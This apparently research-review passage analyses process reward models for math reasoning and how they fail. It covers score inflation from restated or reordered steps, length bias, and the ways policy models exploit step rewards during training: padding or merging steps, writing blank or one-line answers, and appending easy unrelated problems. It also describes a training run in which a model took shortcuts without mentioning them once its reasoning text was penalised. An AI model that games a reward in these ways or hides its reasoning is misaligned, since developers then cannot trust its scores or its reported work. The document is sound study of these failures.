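Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions to problems from MATH-500, GSM8K and PRMBench. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the solutions and then put an error into the middle of half of them. The researchers altered each solution in three ways:

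- They inserted steps that restate earlier ones, such as "Let me restate what we have so far".
- They reordered steps that don't depend on each other.
- They opened steps with phrases such as "Clearly" or "By definition".

Three annotators checked 500 altered solutions without seeing the scores. They judged the reasoning intact in 96.4% of the solutions with restated steps, 88.7% of those with reordered steps and 98.9% of those with confident phrasing. The researchers say they removed the invalid cases, but people checked only this sample, so some of the remaining reordered solutions may be faulty.

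Shihab and colleagues report the loss of correlation between a PRM's score and whether the solution is correct, and the inflation rate, which is the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10% of its original value. Each cell below gives these two measures in that order.

| PRM, as named in *EST-PRM* | Original correlation | Restated steps | Reordered steps | Confident phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
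| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.128 / 22.4% | 0.152 / 32.8% | 0.011 / 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 / 47.6% | 0.035 / 21.5% | 0.015 / 13.9% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | −0.059 / 1.9% | −0.014 / 1.4% | 0.002 / 2.8% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-8B | 0.412 | 0.048 / 11.8% | 0.115 / 30.2% | 0.020 / 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 / 38.8% | 0.049 / 15.1% | 0.010 / 8.1% |

Confident phrasing had little effect on the PRMs' performance. Reordering steps hurt Math-Shepherd's and Skywork's PRMs most, while restating steps hurt Qwen's and DeepSeek's most. RLHFlow's PRM looks robust only because its scores were barely related to correctness even before these changes.

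Some of the model names in *EST-PRM* are doubtful. *EST-PRM* lists a Skywork PRM with 8 billion parameters, but the Skywork PRMs that Xu and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues used have 1.5 and 7 billion. Its RLHFlow identifier lacks the ending "Deepseek-Data", which appears in its own reference list. For the DeepSeek PRM, it cites only the general DeepSeekMath paper, and none of the other studies discussed here uses a PRM called deepseek-math-7b-prm. The Skywork and DeepSeek rows are therefore less trustworthy than the Math-Shepherd and Qwen rows, whose names match known models.

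The inflation rate also depends on a PRM's starting scores. A score above 0.91 can't rise by 10% without exceeding 1, while a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts as inflation. Two PRMs with the same weakness could therefore have very different inflation rates.

Shihab and colleagues attribute the effect of reordering to random noise unrelated to correctness. To cut Math-Shepherd's correlation from 0.381 to 0.229, such noise would need a standard deviation about 1.3 times that of the original scores. But their description of the score distributions suggests that the scores of flawed solutions rose while those of sound ones mostly stayed the same. That would be worse than random noise because it specifically helps flawed solutions.

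### Why restating steps can raise the score

Shihab and colleagues scored every solution by the mean of its step scores. Suppose a solution has k steps with an average score of a, and someone inserts m restatements with an average score of b. If the original steps keep their scores, the new mean is

(k·a + m·b) / (k + m)

Subtracting the old mean, a, gives the change:

m / (k + m) · (b − a)

The fraction is always positive, so the mean rises exactly when b is greater than a, meaning the restatements score above the existing average. For example, adding four restatements that score 0.95 to four steps averaging 0.70 raises the mean to 0.825, an 18% increase, although the restatements add no new reasoning.

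In practice, the original steps' scores may change, because a PRM reads everything before a step when scoring it. Math-Shepherd's mean score fell slightly after the restatements, by 0.027, and its correlation with correctness also fell. Restating steps can therefore make a PRM worse at telling good solutions from bad ones without raising its scores overall.

The effect of adding steps depends heavily on the aggregation rule. If the original steps keep their scores, extra steps can't raise the minimum or the product. Qwen's inflation rate of 47.6% comes from averaging, but the Qwen team recommends the product or minimum for PRMs trained on judge-written labels. Following that advice should greatly reduce inflation from restated steps, though the product would penalise harmless repetition.

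### Attempts to detect the alterations

Shihab and colleagues tried three defences on Math-Shepherd's PRM. The most successful used the lower of two scores, one from the PRM and one from a prompted language model. It flagged 19% of solutions with restated steps and 34% of those with reordered steps, along with 5% to 6% of unaltered ones. A penalty of 0.02 per step flagged 13% and 22%, respectively. The third method looked for scores outside the range of ordinary solutions and caught nothing, because altered solutions still scored within that range.

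Even these modest results may overstate how well the methods would work in practice. The first two methods flag a solution if its adjusted score is more than 10% above that of the unaltered version. Someone using a PRM normally has only one version and can't make that comparison. The length penalty could still be useful as a correction to the score. In the example above, the gain from restating would fall from 0.125 to 0.045.

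### Longer steps

Length bias was already known in reward models that score whole responses. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between score and length across 4,000 chatbot outputs. But longer answers may contain more useful material, so the correlation alone doesn't show that length itself raises scores.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *CoLD* by lengthening steps without changing their meaning. They either duplicated a step or had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite it in more words. In a manual check of 300 rewritten sentences, 95.3% kept their meaning. The PRM they examined consistently scored the longer versions higher.

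They then gave PRMs 16 solutions per problem, eight originals and eight lengthened versions, and selected the solution whose lowest step score was highest. Their correction uses a small second model to estimate how much of a score comes from wordiness, then subtracts that estimate and a penalty for length. The table shows average results on MATH500 and GSM-Plus for solutions written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

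| PRM and its labels | Accuracy, before and after correction | Length of chosen solutions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *CoLD*'s own PRM, human labels | 57.9% / 60.1% | 440 / 315 |
| Math-Shepherd, rollout labels | 59.4% / 59.9% | 364 / 295 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, consensus-filtered labels | 59.5% / 61.7% | 440 / 274 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1, outcome labels | 61.3% / 62.2% | 427 / 260 |

The PRMs' choice of shorter solutions after the correction is weak evidence that they were biased, because a penalty for length would have this effect on any PRM. The gains in accuracy are more informative, because choosing a wordy version of a correct solution doesn't change the answer, and a bias towards wordiness lowers accuracy only when a wordy wrong solution scores higher than a correct one. The gains were small, and with solutions from a weaker policy model the correction lowered EurusPRM's accuracy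 by about a point.

*CoLD* and *Reward Under Attack* both tested a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, but *CoLD* found that extra words raised its scores, while *Reward Under Attack* found that they lowered them by 0.01 on average. The two studies used different solutions and different models to rewrite them, and only *CoLD* duplicated whole steps. Even a tiny shift can matter in best-of-N, where a score of 0.98 beats 0.97, but this doesn't explain why the studies found shifts in opposite directions.

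These experiments compare finished solutions. None of them measures length bias in guided search, where the PRM chooses among candidates at every step, so a slight bias towards wordy steps could add up over a long solution.

### Late steps, and the role of the labels

Prompted judges can also be biased against late steps. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) compared verdicts by GPT-5-mini (gpt-5.4-mini in the appendix) with human labels on 594,690 steps from PRM800K. In the first fifth of a solution, the judge accepted 92.4% of steps and people accepted 89.7%. In the last fifth, the judge accepted only 59.9%, while people accepted 92.1%. It was harshest on late restatements, such as a closing line that repeats the answer.

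The judge also accepted only 62% of steps of 200 to 500 characters, whereas people accepted 92%. This need not contradict *CoLD*, because Murugaboopathy and colleagues compared different steps, not two versions of the same step. Long steps tend to come late and contain more mathematics, and only 3% of the steps exceeded 200 characters. The researchers also counted PRM800K's neutral steps as unsound, although the labelling instructions describe them as correct, which explains some of the disagreement between the judge and people.

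Telling the judge about its bias made it more lenient, which reduced the gap between its overall acceptance rate and people's from 7.8 percentage points to 0.9. However, its accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps barely changed (57.1% before, 58.3% after).

A PRM trained on this judge's labels might learn to distrust late steps. Murugaboopathy and colleagues trained small models on the judge's ratings and on human labels. The average gap between predicted and actual rates of correct steps was 8.4 percentage points with the judge's ratings and 1.5 with human labels. But these models saw only a step's type, position and length and the problem's difficulty, not the text of the step or problem. They could learn little except the labeller's habits, so the result may not carry over to a PRM that reads the solution.

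The perturbation tests can't show whether a PRM's weaknesses come from its labels. The five PRMs in *EST-PRM* differ in their base models and training solutions as well as their labels. In *CoLD*, the correction also helped the PRM trained on human labels, so a bias towards long steps can arise without an LLM labeller. So can the surplus of positive labels that Agrawal and colleagues partly blame for high scores on fluent but wrong steps.

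## What happens when a model is optimised against step scores

The tests above measured how a PRM's score changed when finished solutions were altered. Even when nobody alters the solutions, using a PRM to select them or to supply the reward in training favours whatever scores highest, including flawed solutions that the PRM overrates. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising after the reasoning has stopped improving.

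### Why selection magnifies false positives

Consider a judge that passes or fails whole solutions, and suppose best-of-N picks one of the solutions that pass. Agrawal and colleagues calculate how often that solution will be correct. Let p be the share of the policy model's solutions that are correct, and let α be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions that the judge passes. If the judge never rejects a correct solution, it passes p + (1 − p)α of all solutions. With enough samples at least one will pass, so accuracy tends to the share of passing solutions that are correct:

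p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.3, the ceiling is 68% when α is 0.2 and 90% when α is 0.05. When α is 0.2, a single sample is correct 30% of the time, best-of-4 reaches 61% and best-of-8 reaches 67.5%, so further samples add almost nothing. False positives lower the ceiling most on hard problems. With α still at 0.2, the ceiling is 98% for a problem the policy model solves 90% of the time, but 21% for one it solves 5% of the time.

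Wrongly rejecting correct solutions does less harm. A judge that rejects half of them but never passes a wrong one would reach 94% with 16 samples, and more samples would bring it close to 100%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false negatives only slow the approach to the ceiling. But that holds only when there are no false positives. If the judge rejects a share b of the correct solutions, the ceiling is

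p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, rejecting half of the correct solutions lowers the ceiling from 68% to 52%. A developer who makes a PRM stricter therefore has to count the correct solutions it rejects as well as the incorrect ones it accepts.

Real PRMs give graded scores, and best-of-N keeps the solution with the highest. Accuracy can exceed the ceiling if the top scores mostly go to correct solutions, but it can also fall as N grows. Suppose one solution in 1,000 contains nonsense that makes the PRM score it above every correct solution. At least one such solution appears in 1% of batches of 10 and 63% of batches of 1,000, and best-of-N picks one whenever the batch contains any. In Lightman and colleagues' tests, the PRM's lead was still growing at 1,860 samples per problem, so such solutions must have been rare there.

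### How training amplifies an overrated step

Best-of-N can only choose among solutions that the policy model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes what it writes. The usual aim is a high expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Agrawal and colleagues use a standard formula for the policy that best meets this aim:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

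where r is the step's score and β is the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the new probabilities still have to add up to 1.

Suppose the policy model writes a correct step 90% of the time and a flawed one 10% of the time, and the PRM scores the correct step at 0.7 and the flawed one at 0.9. The flawed step's probability rises from 10% to 45% with β at 0.1, and to 86% with β at 0.05. Adding the same amount to both scores would not change these probabilities, because only the difference between the scores matters.

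Developers often set the penalty much lower. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used 0.001, as did Rahman and colleagues. At that strength, scoring 0.01 higher than an alternative would multiply a step's relative odds by about 22,000 if training reached the optimum. In practice, training stops long before that, so the formula shows only the direction in which training pushes the model.

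A policy model has to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it, but training samples so many solutions that even rare exploits can appear. Cheng and colleagues sampled 512 solutions per training step for 500 steps, or about 256,000 in all, so an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 solutions would appear about 25 times.

### High scores with almost no right answers

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, with PRM scores as the reward. One run used a Skywork PRM with 1.5 billion parameters, and another used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

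With the Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy model had reduced its output to one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Each solution's score under this PRM was its lowest step score, so a solution containing only that error-free sentence received the maximum.

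Tiwari and colleagues then had a language model reword the Skywork-trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The original policy's solutions averaged 0.246. The trained policy's averaged 0.641 before rewording and 0.472 after. Rewording therefore removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395), and the researchers attribute that share to style.

The 57% that remained after rewording isn't evidence of better reasoning. The policy still got almost no training problems right, so a large part of the 57% probably came from wrong content that the PRM scored highly. The researchers don't report how rewording affects the original policy's scores. This omission probably matters little, since rewording lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average in their earlier tests.

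These runs are an extreme case. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one right answer. The policy model's accuracy was also close to zero before training, so it had almost no room to fall, and there were hardly any correct solutions for a good reward to reinforce. Tiwari and colleagues report no comparison run that rewarded right answers on the same problems, and such a run might have failed as well. They found that these PRMs' scores can rise a long way without any gain in accuracy, but the runs don't establish how often that would happen with a stronger policy and more suitable problems.

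A gradient-based search for text that raises the scores of flawed solutions worked well against the smallest PRM tested but had little or no effect on two larger ones.

### Padding, merging and stopping early

A policy model optimised against step scores can raise its reward by changing the number of steps, an exploit that a final-answer check doesn't allow. Whether more steps or fewer help depends on how the reward combines the scores.

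If the reward is the sum of step scores, every extra step with a positive score raises it. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that policy models could get high rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps, and that training with some learned reward models gave worse results than rewarding correct answers alone. The paper's remedies cap the total reward a solution can receive.

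Rahman and colleagues saw padding under a different reward rule. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a generative PRM that judges each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. In one version, 60% of the reward came from the verdict and 40% from the share of steps marked correct. The policy can raise that share by splitting easy steps. If 8 of 10 steps are marked correct, splitting those 8 into 28 raises the share from 80% to 93% (28 of 30) without fixing either error. In one of their examples, a solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with simple additions broken into several intermediate calculations.

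Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps in the solution. The policy model learned to put entire solutions in a single step, which earned a reward of 1 if the PRM approved it, instead of a small fraction for each of many steps.

Rahman and colleagues also saw an exploit that doesn't depend on the number of reasoning steps. The policy model attempted the given problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the reward model judged the added solution. With PRMs, rewards reached the maximum within 50 to 100 training steps while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. Training with an ORM also collapsed, but only after about 400 training steps, so scoring individual reasoning steps wasn't the cause. The researchers avoided this exploit by rewarding only solutions that contained exactly one answer with nothing after it.

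Finally, the policy model can stop without attempting a solution. Some of Cheng and colleagues' policies ended up writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the PRM gave these outputs high scores. A discriminative PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening gets the same score whether it introduces a full solution or is the entire answer.

### How the labels affect the exploit

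Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, which was labelled by people, so human labels evidently don't prevent over-optimisation. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports a comparison in which human labels did worse than a language model's own probabilities.

The researchers compared uPRM with sPRM, a PRM that had the same base model and the same PRM800K solutions but learned from the human labels. They used each PRM as the reward for three policy models, with three runs per combination.

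Training against sPRM collapsed in under 50 steps when the policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and after several hundred when it was the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Training against uPRM ran to the end on both models, a little over 500 steps, with no sign of exploitation.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B exploited both PRMs. After about 30 training steps against sPRM, it wrote blank or nearly blank answers. After about 100 training steps against uPRM, it wrote one correct opening step and stopped. For example, when asked for the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote that 2n − 7 must be 3 or −3 but didn't solve for n, and uPRM scored this answer at 0.99.

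The two PRMs differed in their training method as well as their labels. To separate the two effects, the researchers used uPRM to label the PRM800K solutions, then trained a new PRM on those labels using sPRM's training method. The blank answers did not return, but the policy model wrote its full solution as one long step, which is a much milder fault.

The kind of exploit therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method. This is some of the best evidence that labels affect how a PRM fails under optimisation, but it comes from only one set of human labels, one set of machine labels and one policy model. Nobody has shown what in the human labels makes a blank answer score well. The evidence also suggests that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, since uPRM's average balanced F1 on ProcessBench was only 48.4%.

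### DeepSeek's reasons for not using PRMs

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mainly by rewarding right answers. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives reasons, though no measurements:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be unsatisfactory, and human labelling doesn't scale.
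- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek still considered PRMs good at ranking finished answers and useful in guided search, but judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the added computation.

Defining a step is less of a problem in mathematics, where line breaks work tolerably well, although policy models can manipulate even this convention by merging or splitting steps. The runs described above also support the complaint about reward hacking, but "inevitably" may be too strong, since two policy models finished training against uPRM without any visible exploitation. However, those runs lasted only about 500 training steps.

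### Crediting the worst step

Cheng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to summing step rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward plus all later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that summing imperfect PRM scores also sums their errors, which lets a policy exploit steps whose scores are too high.

Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get none. Here is how the two rules treat a four-step solution with an error in step 3, using a PRM that gives negative scores to wrong steps:

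| Step | PRM score | Credit under summation | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

When step scores are summed, even the wrong step gets positive credit because a high-scoring step follows it. In practice, training subtracts an average over other solutions before updating the policy. Adding another step with a score of 0.9 would raise the sum but not the minimum.

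With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, training on summed step scores collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. One cause was that the PRM gave high scores to reasoning steps that plan or discuss a solution, so the policy learned to talk about the problem without solving it. With the minimum step score instead of the sum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and the best saved version of the model averaged 49.3%.

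Even so, the policy model began to exploit the PRM at training step 270, and Cheng and colleagues saw the same problem in every run that relied on the PRM alone. Scoring a solution by its lowest step score removes the incentive to pad, but it rewards writing less, because each extra step is another chance of a low score. This would explain why the policies trained on minimum scores, including the one from Tiwari and colleagues' run with the Qwen PRM, tended to end up producing very short answers or single steps.

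### Mixing in known answers

As a further remedy, Cheng and colleagues added a verifiable reward, a point for a final answer that matches the known one. They did this for 800 of their 8,000 training problems and used only the PRM for the rest. Training remained stable, and the model averaged 53.3%, compared with 49.3% for the PRM alone and 48.3% for verifiable rewards on all the problems.

That lead comes almost entirely from AMC23, a test with 40 problems, on which the mixed reward gave 82.5% and the other two gave 60.0% each. On the remaining four benchmarks, the averages were 46.0% for the mixed reward, 45.4% for the PRM and 45.3% for verifiable rewards. Cheng and colleagues also report the best version saved during each run, which favours lucky results. With two other policy models, the mixed reward led by two to three points, and those gains depended less on AMC23. Mixing in known answers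 probably helps, but by less than the headline figure.

Adding verifiable rewards didn't reliably prevent exploitation in later tests. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used Cheng and colleagues' code and added verifiable rewards to 10% of the data. All three policy models still exploited sPRM, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did so earlier than it had without verifiable rewards. The two teams' PRMs had different base models, which may partly explain why their results differed. The later team suggests that using verifiable rewards on more of the data, or giving them more weight, might help.

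Policy models can exploit answer checks as well. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in a mixed run, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had started to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and these ruined the model within about five updates. The PRM did not catch the repetition, apparently because its training data contained nothing like it. The researchers tried giving such solutions no reward, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

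### Updating the PRM during training

A fixed PRM remains vulnerable to exploits that appear during training. *Process Reinforcement through IMplicit rEwards* (2025) therefore introduced PRIME, which keeps retraining the PRM on the policy model's latest solutions. This would be too expensive with ordinary step labels, so PRIME uses an implicit PRM, which needs only outcome labels.

For each batch, the policy model writes several solutions per problem, and a program checks their final answers. The results update the implicit PRM, and its step scores are combined with the answer checks to train the policy. If the policy finds a trick that scores well but gives wrong answers, the next updates should lower the trick's score, but nothing corrects a trick that still gives right answers.

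PRIME also has a weakness common to implicit PRMs. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) notes that they are trained only to score complete solutions, but reinforcement learning uses their scores for partial ones. A PRM can therefore become good at telling right answers from wrong ones even if its scores for individual steps don't mean very much.

The available comparisons with other methods don't show a clear advantage for PRIME. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9%, and their own model trained on verifiable rewards alone averaged 48.3%. Rahman and colleagues list PRIME at 43.6% on a different set of benchmarks, and their own run with verifiable rewards at 43.9%. The models in each comparison learned from different data, so neither isolates the effect of updating the PRM. Updating also requires known answers, which removes one of the main reasons for using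 a PRM.

### Training the PRM to compare steps

Since only differences between scores affect the policy, a PRM could learn from comparisons instead of separate labels. Agrawal and colleagues' method, PRISM, takes a correct and an incorrect next step for the same partial solution and minimises

−ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ is the correct step's score, r⁻ the incorrect one's, and σ the sigmoid function. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores grows, whatever their absolute level. If the scores are 0.85 and 0.80, ordinary cross-entropy treats the 0.80 as a serious mistake, while the contrastive loss only tries to widen the gap.

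PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, the researchers took a later step from the same solution and treated it as a wrong next step. For example, when solving a quadratic equation, writing down the root before doing the algebra counts as wrong, even if the root is right. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs. Training started with pairs that the PRM already separated easily, then moved to pairs with smaller score gaps.

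Agrawal and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and reduced its false-positive rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. Both the contrastive loss and the extra data contributed. Contrastive training on a small set of pairs lowered the rate to 61.1%, while ordinary training on the larger set lowered it only to 67.0%.

However, the PRM also rejected 12.7% of correct steps, up from 4.3%. If these rates applied to whole solutions and 30% of solutions were correct, the best-of-N ceiling would rise from 37% to 44%, or to 47% without the extra rejections.

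After the last round of training, the PRM's average balanced F1 across the four ProcessBench sets was about 72%, down from about 73%. On OlympiadBench, it found the first error in 58.5% of the flawed solutions, up from 54.6%, but passed only 72.6% of the sound ones, down from 85.5%. Treating later steps as wrong may be partly responsible for that drop, since it trains the PRM to give low scores to true statements that appear early, which are common in concise solutions.

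PRISM also discards pairs in which the PRM already scores the wrong step higher, on the grounds that they are too hard to learn from reliably, even though these are the cases a policy model would exploit.

Agrawal and colleagues report consistent gains in best-of-N and guided search, but their evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in two runs, one against the original PRM and one against the PRM after PRISM. Accuracy was higher with PRISM on GSM8K (42.5% against 31.2%) and MATH-500 (15.8% against 14.2%), but slightly lower on OlympiadBench (4.0% against 5.0%). The paper gives no score for the policy model before training. These results look low for a Qwen model of that size, so both runs may have made it worse, though less so with PRISM.

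### Training runs that improved the policy

PRMs have also worked as rewards. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B against Math-Shepherd's step scores in 2023 and raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The table gives average accuracy in later runs. The averages cover different benchmarks for each PRM, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| PRM and source of its labels | Policy model | Before training | Known answers only | PRM only | PRM, with known answers for 10% |
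|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURE's PRM, people | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| PURE's PRM, people | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| PURE's PRM, people | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| uPRM, model probabilities | Qwen2.5-7B | – | 47.7% | 48.6% | 48.2% |
| uPRM, model probabilities | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | – | 52.6% | 54.3% | 54.1% |
| uPRM, model probabilities | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | – | 43.2% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
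| Generative PRM, votes by a judge | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5% | 43.9% | 47.4% | – |

Training with PRM rewards matches or beats training with rewards based on known answers in nearly every row. But some of these figures, including all of uPRM's results with Qwen2.5-7B, come from checkpoints saved before the policy model began to exploit the PRM. A developer who has known answers for a test set can stop training in time. Otherwise, it is hard to tell from a rising reward whether the model is improving or exploiting the PRM, although a sudden drop in answer length is a useful warning.

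PRMs also seem to speed up training. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, policies trained with a PRM reached the same MATH-500 accuracy in about 30% as many steps as the policy trained only on verifiable rewards.

The last row is Rahman and colleagues' best result across six benchmarks, with a 14-billion-parameter PRM that writes out its reasoning about each step. Several of the benchmarks are small, and the lead on AIME 2024 is only one problem. But the lead remains when they average 16 attempts per problem, with about 45% compared with 41% for verifiable rewards. Random rewards produced no improvement, so further training alone doesn't explain the gain. The labels came from Qwen3-32B, a larger model than the policy, and some of the gain may reflect what the PRM learned from that larger model.

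This reward was the PRM's final yes-or-no verdict, given after it had checked every step and applied equally to the whole solution. Because the reward didn't use the individual step scores, the policy had no step average to inflate. Written reasoning made a big difference. On three of the benchmarks, Rahman and colleagues report 41.1% with written reasoning, 34.0% with bare step verdicts and 33.5% with an ORM.

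Using the step verdicts in a limited way raised the score further, to 44.0%. In solutions that did better than average, only the steps marked correct got credit, and in those that did worse, only the steps marked incorrect got blame. But without a penalty on the number of steps, this version also made solutions longer and longer. The PRM marked few of their steps incorrect, so almost every step got credit.

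Majority voting can produce good labels but still work badly as a reward. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded the policy model for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did when the reward used known answers. After 150 training steps it collapsed, because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Penalties on written reasoning

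Training on written reasoning can also change what a model reveals about its behaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall didn't mean that it took fewer shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

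Scoring steps for correctness affects a model's text differently from penalising remarks that reveal its behaviour. In a written proof, the steps themselves are being judged, so the proof improves if a policy model learns to avoid dividing by zero. A remark such as "I'll skip this check" is evidence of what the model is doing, and deleting it doesn't change the behaviour but makes it harder to detect. If a PRM judges only whether each step is mathematically valid, that criterion gives no grounds for penalising an honest remark of this kind.

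The distinction is less clear when a PRM scores the rough working of a reasoning model, which often includes false starts and corrections. Penalising these as errors could teach the model to omit them from its working without reasoning any better. The PRM studies above measured rewards and accuracy, which wouldn't reveal such a change.
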